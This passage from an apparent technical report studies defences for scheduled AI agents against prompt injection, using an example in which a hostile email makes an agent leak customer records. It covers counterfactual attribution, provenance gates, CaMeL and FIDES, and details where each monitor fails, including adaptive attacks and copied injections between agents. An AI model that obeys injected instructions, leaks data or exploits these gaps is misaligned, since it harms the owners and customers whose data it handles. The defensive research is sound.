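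On an average day, the monitor detects $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$ hostile calls and raises about $0.005 \times 80{,}000 = 400$ false alarms. If $h$ is the share of calls that are hostile, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{dh}{dh + f(1-h)} \approx 0.0019$$

About one alarm in 530 is genuine. Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take the company 33 hours of staff time a day. If the monitor blocks calls and stops the run, as Defender does, a false alarm would also end about one run in forty early.

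Checking fewer calls would help more than raising the detection rate. Perfect detection would find only another 0.04 hostile calls a day and leave the 400 false alarms unchanged. Reading a stock level can't harm anyone by itself, and an email the agent sends before reading anything from outside can't result from a hostile message in that run. Suppose that only 1,600 of the 80,000 calls are consequential and follow outside text, and that these include all the hostile calls.

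| | Checking every call | Checking consequential calls after outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked per day | 80,000 | 1,600 |
| Hostile calls detected | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| False alarms | 400 | 8 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 0.19% | 8.7% |

The company now has about nine alarms a day, which one person could review in under an hour. To raise that few alarms while checking every call, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, fifty times lower.

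The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the calls left in the group are the difficult ones, such as replies to strangers. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.5% of all calls may flag a much larger share of these, and at 5% there would be 80 false alarms a day. Small firms also face a different problem. With 120 calls a day, the bicycle firm would get about four false alarms a week from a monitor that checked everything. Its staff could easily handle that many, but on these assumptions they would see about 500 false alarms for each hostile call, and by then they might be dismissing alarms as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

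The calculation also assumes that every hostile call falls within the smaller group. In the false bookkeeper case, one could fall outside it. If the agent copies a confirmation because of its own saved note, a monitor that counts only fresh emails and web pages as outside text may never check that call. If half of the hostile calls came from memory, the monitor would detect 0.38 a day instead of 0.76, with the same eight false alarms. To include those calls, the monitor would have to track which of the agent's notes contain outside text.

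## Testing whether a tool output caused a call

A full log of the 10:00 run would show that the bicycle firm's agent read a hostile email and later sent the customer list to an outsider. That sequence suggests that the email caused the call but doesn't prove it, because the agent had also read its standing instruction and the repair shop's order. To test this, an investigator has to change what the agent read and run the step again.

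### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test compares what an agent did with what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. Suppose the agent proposes a tool call $c$ at step $t$. The test works as follows:

1. Keep the standing instruction $T_u$ and the agent's earlier actions $A_{1:t-1}$ exactly as they were.
2. Replace the earlier tool outputs $O_{1:t-1}$ with neutralised versions $\tilde{O}_{1:t-1}$, which contain the same facts but don't push the agent towards any action.
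3. Have the same model choose its next action from this altered context.
4. Check whether the same call appears.

If the call appears again, the instruction and the facts were enough to produce it. If it disappears, it depended on the push.

Neutralising an output is different from deleting it. Without the repair shop's email, the agent would not know that anyone had ordered brake cables, so it would not send its ordinary confirmation either, and that would make the confirmation look suspicious.

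A model can respond differently to the same context, so an exact version of the test has to use probabilities. He and colleagues define the "control effect" of the tool outputs on a call as

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log \Pr(c \mid T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}) - \log \Pr(c \mid T_u, A_{1:t-1}, \tilde{O}_{1:t-1})$$

If the agent makes a call 90% of the time with the original outputs and 1% of the time with the neutralised ones, the effect is $\log 90$, or about 4.5. If it makes the call equally often with both, the effect is zero.

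Outsiders usually can't compute this for commercial models, because the providers don't reveal the probabilities. Neutralising text is also imprecise, because an investigator can't cut just the words that prompted the call without already knowing what caused it. The investigator therefore needs to treat the outputs the same way whichever call is under suspicion.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reverse test. It hides the user's request, keeps the tool outputs and checks whether the agent still makes the same call. If it does, the outputs must have been enough to cause the call. This test suits an agent that summarises web pages better than one that handles orders. An order is itself a request, so the bicycle firm's agent might confirm it even without the standing instruction, and the test would then flag legitimate work.

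### How AttriGuard runs the test

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, runs a counterfactual test before each tool call:

1. The agent reads its full context and proposes one or more calls.
2. A second language model rewrites the newest tool output. It turns computer-readable structures into ordinary sentences, and commands into reports of what the text states. A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons, so that a "required" payment becomes one that the text claims is relevant.
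3. AttriGuard combines the task, the agent's actual earlier actions and the rewritten outputs into a second context. The agent's model chooses its next calls again from this context.
4. AttriGuard compares the two sets of calls. It blocks a call if the second set doesn't use the same tool, and runs it if the tool and arguments both match. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call fits the task.
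5. In place of a blocked call's result, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, and continues its work.

A harmless call could disappear from the comparison run by chance, and AttriGuard reduces that risk in several ways. It returns to the agent's real history at every step, so small differences between the two runs can't accumulate. Its judge can accept a reworded email. It also tells the model to issue independent calls together, because one run might otherwise postpone a call that the other makes immediately. But AttriGuard takes only one comparison response per step, so it can't always distinguish chance from a real effect.

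AttriGuard also gives some protection to calls that rightly depend on data, because the agent works from the original outputs and AttriGuard uses the rewritten ones only for comparison. If the rewriting garbled a stock figure, the garbled figure would not end up in a real order. When the researchers made GPT-4.1-mini work directly from the rewritten outputs, it completed 61.8% of tasks instead of 70.6%.

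He et al. tested AttriGuard against four fixed types of attack, mainly on AgentDojo. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, all from 2024 or 2025. The table compares AttriGuard with MELON and with CaMeL, which plans the task before the agent reads any outside text.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task |
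|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, none | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 11 |
| Gemini, MELON | 54.3% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17 |
| Gemini, CaMeL | 38.0% | 42.5% | 0% | 165 |
| Gemini, AttriGuard | 67.4% | 52.3% | 0% | 32 |
| Llama, none | 59.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 14 |
| Llama, MELON | 54.3% | 45.5% | 10.5% | 29 |
| Llama, CaMeL | 37.0% | 39.3% | 0% | 105 |
| Llama, AttriGuard | 54.3% | 48.0% | 0% | 41 |

AttriGuard stopped every attack in this comparison and added far less time than CaMeL. An extra 20 or 30 seconds hardly matters for a job that runs overnight, though on Llama AttriGuard also doubled the number of tokens. Gemini completed nine more of the 92 tasks with AttriGuard than without it. A security check is unlikely to make a model better at its tasks, so this gain probably comes from chance or from the added instruction about issuing calls together. Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20% on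 travel tasks, which can take up to 18 calls, and each extra call is another chance for AttriGuard to mistake a harmless difference for an attack.

Defences tested only on fixed attacks have generally done worse against attackers who adapt. AttriGuard held up fairly well against an attacker that knew how it worked and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama.

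AttriGuard's results on AgentDojo may still overstate how well it works. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more, and outside content in such benchmarks rarely contains legitimate instructions. AgentDojo therefore has few of the cases that are hardest for a counterfactual test.

An outside team got more mixed results. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran AttriGuard on 14 tasks in which a legitimate action needed information from a tool. When they added text that conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome they tracked occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent usually did what the user wanted. But AttriGuard also blocked nine legitimate calls, and in all nine cases the agent never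 achieved the authorised result. At the bicycle firm, a block like that could leave an order unanswered, and the run could end without any sign of trouble.

Ahad and colleagues also found that the version of AttriGuard they tested could let the agent's next calls run unchecked after a block. Of 168 sensitive calls, 18 ran this way. They reproduced the problem and fixed it with a local patch, so the fault is in that version, not in the counterfactual test.

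### AgentArmor's graph of a run

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, proposed checking an agent's run as if it were a computer program. Programmers have long drawn graphs to trace how one part of a program affects another. AgentArmor builds a similar graph while the agent works:

1. It creates a node for each prompt, tool, argument and output, and for each file or other piece of data that a tool uses.
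2. A language model reads the run so far and identifies which earlier text led the agent to choose a tool and which text supplied each argument. AgentArmor adds these links to the graph.
3. A registry of tools supplies effects that the log doesn't show. For example, copying a code repository creates a new folder.
4. Each node receives a low, medium or high label for confidentiality and another for integrity, which here means how far the system can trust it. If several sources feed into a node, it takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them.
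5. AgentArmor stops the run if confidential data would reach a less confidential place, or if untrusted material would influence something that requires higher integrity. Other rules can cover particular cases, such as sending a file only to members of a certain group.

AgentArmor's confidentiality rule could catch the bicycle firm's leak, because customer records would be flowing to an outside address. Its integrity rule is harder to set because, as with IFTTT, the repair shop's genuine order also comes from an untrusted email.

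On AgentDojo, AgentArmor cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 41% to 3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 73% to 72%. The models tested ranged from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the agents on sale in late 2026. AgentArmor took about 21 seconds and spent most of that time building the graph.

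AgentArmor uses a language model to infer what caused what, instead of rerunning the step as AttriGuard does. That model reads the same hostile text as the agent, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes leave room for attacks. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue more generally that reading a finished log can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want causal claims to include an actual rerun, or at least a method validated against reruns. AgentArmor's advantage is that its rules specify what may flow where, while a rerun can show that a call depended on an email but not whether that dependence is acceptable to the firm.

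### The orders mailbox again

Applied to the 10:00 run, AttriGuard's version of the test should give these results.

| Proposed call | With neutralised outputs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Same call, because there is no output yet | Run |
| Look up brake cables | Same call, because the order is still there | Run |
| Add the order to the repair shop's record | Same call | Run |
| Send the repair shop a confirmation | Same recipient, perhaps different wording | Run if the judge accepts the wording |
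| Fetch all customer records | No such call | Block |
| Email the list to the outside address | The agent never gets this far | – |

The neutralised email would still mention that someone wants the customer list, but a reasonably capable model instructed to handle new orders has no reason to act on that.

An investigator who runs the test after the leak should begin with the request for all customer records, not the email that followed it. The test keeps earlier actions as they were, so if they include fetching every customer's details, the model may continue with the plan even after the investigator neutralises the hostile line. A result in *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. Their system cleans suspicious tool outputs and hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading them. Leaving that reasoning visible raised the share of successful attacks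 from 0.29% to 1.75%.

The investigator can also rerun the step many times, which there is rarely time to do in a live check. Suppose the agent requests all customer records in 18 of 20 reruns with the original emails and in none of 20 with the neutralised ones. This difference would leave little doubt that the emails influenced the request, although the true rate with neutralised emails could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Neutralising one email at a time would then show which one was responsible.

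Such reruns need a faithful copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued runs from restored copies of each state. The copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position, and the differences disappeared once the researchers restored it.

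Their experiment used no language model, and an exact replay may be impossible with hosted models. The bicycle firm can avoid part of this problem by replaying the recorded outputs instead of querying its stock again. It should also start by rerunning the step with the original emails, to check that the suspicious call still appears.

### Calls that both the owner and the attacker want

If a stranger orders brake cables and demands an immediate confirmation, the agent would have confirmed the order even without the demand. The call passes the test, which is the correct result because the firm wanted the order confirmed.

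The test is less useful when an attacker's goal looks like a sensible step in the task. All the adaptive attacks that got past AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacking program removed its commands and left only a hint that more information was available there. The AttriGuard paper doesn't count this as a wrong attribution, since looking up more information could help with the user's task. But the visit lets the attacker put another page of text into the agent's context.

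### The right tool with the wrong address

Suppose the bicycle firm tells its agent to email a weekly sales report to a named accountant, and a hostile email gets the agent to send it elsewhere. The rerun should produce the accountant's address, so the judge can reject the one the agent chose. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catches this kind of change without a rerun. A second model, which is not given the raw outside text, compares the tool, its purpose and its arguments with the user's request and a summary of earlier steps. In the paper's tests, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.65%, while usefulness fell by an average of 1.45%.

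Both methods work less well if the instruction omits the address. In the earlier example of the supplier's changed bank account, the email contains no command to remove, so the rewritten email still states the same account and the second run also pays into it.

Ahad and colleagues studied this problem with 24 sets of matched cases. In one set, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. Her account number comes from the user in the first version and from a legitimate banking tool in the second. In the third, the money goes to Mallory. The researchers scored each call with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, which compares how much the user's request and the outside text each influenced the call.

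Moving a necessary detail from the user to the tool made the harmless call look more like an attack in all 24 cases. With Llama as the scoring model, this shifted the score by about 1.2 on average, while changing the action to an unauthorised one shifted it by about 0.5. With a threshold lenient enough to avoid every false alarm, the measure caught 25% of the unauthorised calls. Unauthorised calls still looked more like attacks on average, so the score carried some information.

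AttriGuard had trouble with the same cases. It allowed every run with harmless outside text. When that text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised calls and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the unauthorised calls matched the second run exactly, so they never reached the judge. The researchers supplied the calls and built the cases to be difficult, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. The results show that a perfect result on AgentDojo doesn't carry over to tasks that leave an important detail to a tool.

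### An action that never happens

A hostile email can also stop an agent from doing its job. Suppose it claims that staff are handling all of today's orders by phone, and the agent ends its run without recording the repair shop's order. AttriGuard checks the calls that an agent proposes, and if there are none, as here, it returns the final message.

It could also look for calls that appear only in the second run, such as the missing order. That would raise more false alarms, because the agent often postpones something in one run that it does immediately in the other. AgentArmor has a similar gap. Its graph doesn't represent the decision to stop, so Wang and colleagues say it can't handle attacks that prevent an agent from working.

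A missing action isn't a zero-click action by this report's definition, but the repair shop still wouldn't get its cables. For a repetitive job, the program can do a simpler check at the end of each run by counting the orders in the mailbox and comparing the total with the number of records the agent updated.

### Influence spread over several outputs

CausalArmor removes one source at a time and measures how much the call depended on it. Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may spread their influence over several sources to weaken this signal. Suppose two emails both propose sending out the customer list, and either would be enough. The agent makes the call 90% of the time with both emails or with one, and 0.1% of the time with neither. Removing one email changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence:

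$$\log 0.9 - \log 0.9 = 0$$

Removing both gives $\log 0.9 - \log 0.001$, or about 6.8. AttriGuard should detect this attack because it neutralises all the outputs together, but its result would not show which emails were responsible.

An investigator can divide the responsibility with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The calculation adds the sources in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. In this example, whichever email comes first adds 6.8 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 3.4. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values for the steps of an agent's run by repeatedly resampling them and comparing the outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its validation used only two synthetic models, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown. The number of combinations doubles with each extra source, so a mailbox with twenty emails has over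 a million.

### Broad standing instructions

Suppose the bicycle firm replaces its instruction about orders with "deal with anything urgent". The counterfactual test then loses much of its value, for the following reasons:

1. The test shows whether a call depended on how the tool outputs steered the agent.
2. That dependence is evidence of an attack only if the owner had not left the decision to those outputs.
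3. A broad instruction leaves many decisions to them.
4. Legitimate calls may therefore disappear in the test, while an attacker's calls may survive it.
5. So the result reveals little about whether the owner authorised the call.

The second premise follows from the difference between dependence and authorisation, while the fourth depends on how agents behave. A landlord might email that a pipe has burst and ask the firm to book a plumber. If the test neutralises that request, the agent might no longer make the booking, although the firm would have wanted it. A fraudster might state as fact that a supplier will cancel tomorrow's delivery over an unpaid invoice. That statement contains no command to neutralise, so an agent told to deal with urgent matters may pay the invoice in both the original and the neutralised run.

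How much a blocked call reveals can be expressed as a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\Pr(\text{the test blocks a call} \mid \text{unauthorised})}{\Pr(\text{the test blocks a call} \mid \text{authorised})}$$

If the test blocks 95% of unauthorised calls and 5% of authorised ones, $R$ is 19, and a block is strong evidence that a call was unauthorised. If $R$ is 1, a block is no evidence. The rates that Ahad and colleagues measured for AttriGuard give a ratio of about 0.8, too uncertain to distinguish from 1, and their tasks left only one detail open. When an instruction leaves the choice of action open, the test has even less information for telling authorised calls from unauthorised ones.

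Other results support this. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks into three categories by how much they leave to outside content, and finds that defences work less well the more a task leaves open. These categories apply to the bicycle firm.

| Standing instruction | What it leaves to tool outputs | What a blocked call would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Send the accountant this fixed reminder every Monday | Nothing | Outside text very probably caused it |
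| Confirm each new order to the customer who placed it | The customer, product and quantity | An attack if the action is unrelated to orders, but little if only a detail is wrong |
| Deal with anything urgent | The action itself | Very little |

AgentArmor had most trouble with tasks in the last category. In one, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the attacker had written some of them. AgentArmor detected 93% of successful attacks on GPT-4o overall, but only 40% of those that used such direct instructions. He et al. excluded 62 of 944 attack cases from their tests because they involved either complete delegation or no tool call. They argue that attribution isn't wrong when delegation is complete, but that it can't establish whether the delegated content is genuine. That describes the test fairly, but a firm whose agent "deals with" its mailbox can't exclude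 cases of complete delegation.

The same email can be harmless under one user's instruction and an attack under another's, so a classifier that reads only the email can't be right in both cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of professional-looking emails that differed in one clause, in which the sender claimed an authority the user might or might not have granted. The filter Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

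### What narrow tasks cost

Owners can avoid much of this difficulty by writing narrower instructions, as OpenAI advises. The company warns that a request to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes an agent easier to mislead. Fortune (2025) reported similar advice from the company that December. The owner of a scheduled agent can follow this advice easily, because one carefully written instruction applies to every later run.

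But a narrow instruction covers only what the owner foresaw. If the bicycle firm's agent may only record and confirm orders, a customer who writes at night to correct a delivery address has to wait until morning, when the parcel may already have gone. The firm can add address corrections to the instruction, then cancellations, then returns. For each one, someone has to decide what the agent may do and which details it may take from an email. A busy owner may prefer to write "and anything similar", which brings back the original problem.

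AgentArmor's results show the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues tried a configuration that stops agents from following instructions found in files and other outputs, and it caught more attacks but also stopped more legitimate runs. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces a benchmark of tasks whose details the agent can learn only from what it reads, with ten tasks in each of four settings.

The bicycle firm could keep the broad wording for judgements and use narrow wording for actions. If it told the agent to alert the staff to anything urgent, the agent could assess every email, but its only action would be to send a message to a fixed address. The staff would then have to deal with the burst pipe themselves. A hostile email could still make the agent wake them for nothing. It could also persuade the agent that a real emergency could wait, and a test of the agent's calls would miss that.

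## Tracking where text came from before allowing a call

In provenance tracking, a program labels every piece of text with its source, passes those labels on to whatever the model writes after reading it, and checks them before running a consequential action. This approach assumes that an email the model has read influenced its later tool calls, whereas a counterfactual test is meant to detect whether it did.

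### How labels spread

The underlying rule is older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed that anything a program computes from several inputs should inherit the labels of all of them. Maloyan and Namiot apply the rule to agents. In their system, a label records the channel through which text arrived, the person or organisation behind it, and the device. Let $\tau(b)$ be the labels that a piece of text $b$ receives when it enters the system, and $\Pi(b)$ the labels of everything that contributed to it. For text derived from inputs $b_1, \ldots, b_n$,

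$$\Pi(f(b_1, \ldots, b_n)) = \bigcup_i \big(\tau(b_i) \cup \Pi(b_i)\big)$$

Labels accumulate and stay attached. If the model summarises a stranger's email in its own words, the summary keeps the stranger's label, which prevents the source laundering that Zhang and colleagues described. A tool call inherits the labels of everything in the context because nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used.

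In the bicycle firm's 10:00 run, the label F stands for the firm, R for the repair shop and E for the sender of the hostile enquiry. The firm trusts only F, which covers its instruction, its tools and its own records. A strict rule would block any consequential action that carries R or E.

| Proposed call | Labels on the call | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | F | Allow |
| Look up brake cables | F, R, E | No check, because a lookup changes nothing |
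| Add the order to the repair shop's record | F, R, E | Block |
| Send the repair shop a confirmation | F, R, E | Block |
| Fetch all customer records | F, R, E | Block |
| Email the list to the outside address | F, R, E | Block |

The rule stops the leak but also the order, because both carry the same labels. Trusting the repair shop would not help, since the agent read the two emails in one run and E's label is on everything after that. If the firm started a fresh run for each email, the order would carry only F and R, and the firm could then trust established customers.

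### From a warning to a gate

Maloyan and Namiot compare three levels of protection:

1. With no check, the program runs every call the model emits.
2. With labels as a warning, the program shows the model where each text came from and tells it to refuse requests from untrusted sources. OpenClaw's markers around outside content work this way, and they mostly failed in the scheduled-job test.
3. With a gate outside the model, the program itself checks the labels and blocks the call if they fail, whatever the model has concluded.

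Let $\Pi_\alpha$ be all the labels on a proposed action $\alpha$, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of sources the owner trusts. The gate's main rule is

$$\text{Allow}(\alpha) \iff \Pi_\alpha \subseteq \mathcal{T} \ \text{ or the owner has approved exactly } \alpha$$

The gate also blocks any action that has an unlabelled input, and any action that changes something but isn't of a kind the gate recognises. The recognised kinds include sending messages, writing files, editing schedules and installing skills. Reading a contact list also counts as consequential, with a default limit of ten reads in 24 hours.

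An approval here is much narrower than OpenClaw's "allow-always". The program computes a hash of the action's kind, inputs, arguments, target and device, and the owner approves that hash on separate hardware that the model can't write to. The approval works only once and expires after a set time. If the destination address changes afterwards, the hash no longer matches. In the scheduled-job scenario, the gate would block the job from being created because the saved note still carries the email sender's label. The owner would see the stranger's address before deciding, although Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may misread a long request.

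### What the theorem guarantees

Maloyan and Namiot prove that, under seven assumptions, every action that passes the gate either comes entirely from trusted sources or has the owner's fresh approval for that exact action.

| Assumption | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Every read and write of labelled material passes through one of ten checkpoints | Code tests for five of the ten, on the scheduling path |
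| Labels come from an authenticated source, and the model can't edit them | Tests that the relevant OpenClaw code exists |
| The program can list every input to an action, or else refuses it | Code tests on the same path |
| Approvals arrive only through a channel the model can't write to | Assumed |
| Nobody can forge an approval | Assumed |
| Each approval works only once, even if two actions arrive together | Assumed |
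| Different actions don't produce the same hash | Assumed |

Their code has 42 tests. Twenty-three check the gate's decisions, including its response to a reused approval, and 13 confirm that OpenClaw contains the lines of code the argument relies on. Three replay the scheduled-job scenario at each level of protection. The last three put the gate around stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduling functions. In these tests, the gate blocked the stranger's job and allowed one that came only from the owner.

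These tests show that the gate follows its own rules in the cases tried. Maloyan and Namiot have not deployed it or measured how many attacks it stops. They also have not measured how much ordinary work it blocks, but their planned study includes 50 harmless tasks for this purpose.

The proof is short because the gate's rule is nearly the same as the conclusion. The assumptions are harder to satisfy, especially the one about checkpoints. A skill that contacts the internet directly bypasses the gate, so Maloyan and Namiot also require a sandbox to restrict what the skill's code can do.

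The theorem also covers only untrusted sources. The bicycle firm's faulty records tool counts as trusted, so in a run with no outside text, the gate would let the agent follow the tool's advice to delete a customer's record.

### Keeping hostile text away from the planner

Maloyan and Namiot's gate lets the model read hostile text and then checks its actions. Two designs from 2025 instead keep such text away from the model that plans the task. Both build on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which the model with tools never sees untrusted text and a quarantined model without tools reads it.

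CaMeL came from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years in which he had seen very little progress. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the whole task.
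2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool output in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs to extract something from the text, such as a quantity, it sends the text to the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter tracks the sources of every value and checks them against the owner's policies before each tool call.

An email can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch.

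*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. FIDES replaces untrusted text with the name of a variable. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or ask the quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but the planner's context then counts as untrusted, and the policies may block later calls.

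FIDES can also limit the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", or to an option from a fixed list. A hostile email might cause the wrong answer, but a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little to describe a new action. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent checks three emails for a meeting request. The planner receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it.

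The bicycle firm's job would suit either design. The quarantined model would classify each email as an order or not and extract the product and quantity. The planner would then update the record and confirm the order to the sender. The firm's instruction would determine the calls, and the email would supply only some of their arguments. FIDES lets a policy accept untrusted arguments in a call if the planner chose that call in a trusted context. Maloyan and Namiot's gate would block the same update because it counts arguments among the sources. The hostile line about the customer list would never reach the planner, but a stranger could still place a false order for five hundred cables.

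FIDES also labels data with the people allowed to read it, and anything derived from two sources may go only to people who can read both. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about them. After the assistant has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are

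$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

so it can't write to Marco without a person's approval. The same rule would stop the bicycle firm's customer list from going to an outsider. It would also stop the confirmation to the repair shop if the planner had read both emails in one context, which is another reason to handle each email separately.

This protection covers what the agent sends, but not what an observer could infer from its choice of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES for this gap. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would require forbidding almost every outside action once an agent has read anything private.

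### Results since 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, but with the checks, none succeeded against any agent. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
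| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Hiding untrusted text let FIDES complete some of the tasks that the checks had blocked, but it still completed far fewer than the unprotected agent. Many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and opening the file made the context untrusted.

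*AgentDyn* describes CaMeL's early results on AgentDojo as near-zero attack success with high usefulness. On AgentDyn's own 60 tasks, which all require the agent to change its plan after reading something, CaMeL completed none with any of four models. Without a defense, the same models completed between 10% and 60% of the tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that says little about its security because it completed no tasks.

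Newer models work better under CaMeL's restrictions. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

In one test that revealed a weakness, a user asked three cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database entry contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent did not use the instruction in its planning, but it copied the summary containing it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

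Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making the agents pass outside data separately from instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and zero with the fix. The attacks were static, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

In November 2026, *The Devil is in the Context* tested several defences on newly generated attacks. CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest rate of any defence, but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages are consistent with 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have let one attack through and PromptArmor three, so the difference in task completion is much clearer than the difference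 in attack success.

There is little evidence yet on attackers who adapt to checks outside the model. In a small test of one such check, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found attack success rates of 2.6% with adaptation and 4.2% without. Attack success against defences inside the model has risen from near zero to over 90% under comparable adaptive attacks. The test did not include CaMeL.

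Some products also track provenance, though only as an experimental feature. Microsoft has added FIDES to Agent Framework, its kit for building agents, and label tracking to GitHub's command-line coding agent. GitHub's tool server can label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This shortcut is convenient, but it would label a stranger's bug report as trusted if an employee pasted it into a private repository.

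In Agent Framework, a developer can have FIDES block a forbidden call, ask a person, or only log what it would have blocked. One untrusted item normally makes the rest of the run untrusted, which Microsoft lists as a current limitation.

### When almost every run reads a stranger's mail

That limitation matters most for scheduled agents whose job is to read outside text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem "label explosion", in which everything carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. At the bicycle firm, a strict gate would block both consequential actions for every order. If thirty orders arrived in a day, someone would have to approve sixty actions by hand, which would remove most of the reason for having the agent.

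Shi and colleagues propose a more flexible rule based on a ratio, the system's trust in the agent's current state divided by the risk of the action. The system allows the action if the ratio is high, blocks it if the ratio is low, and refers it to a person if the ratio falls in between. In an unattended run, no one is there to review the in-between actions, so the program must wait, allow them, or block them.

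In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the share of tasks an agent can finish without any approvals, which is what matters for scheduled runs. They used AgentDojo and OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 model.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Needs approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Needs approval only when the labels break a policy | 35.5% |
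| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner the policies that apply, so the planner can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. It can also request a person's approval for a piece of data instead of for each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. That would help an owner who is present, but someone would still have to approve the email when the agent runs at night.

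The owner of an unattended agent has four main ways to avoid both the blocked work and the constant requests.

The owner could approve narrow types of action in advance. For example, the bicycle firm could let its agent send a fixed confirmation to the address that placed an order and add up to fifty items to that customer's record. Ordinary orders would then go through at any hour, while the leak would still be blocked. But this gives up the theorem's guarantee, because the owner approves a type of action before knowing the details of each one. The protection also depends on how tight the limits are. Permission to "reply to customers" would have let the agent send the records that Zenity's emails extracted.

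**Queuing actions for the morning.** The agent reads the mail and prepares everything overnight, and a person approves the exact actions at nine. This keeps the guarantee but delays the actions, and the stock may have changed by then. A long queue can also cause approval fatigue, so the firm should queue only unusual actions and rely on narrow permissions for the rest.

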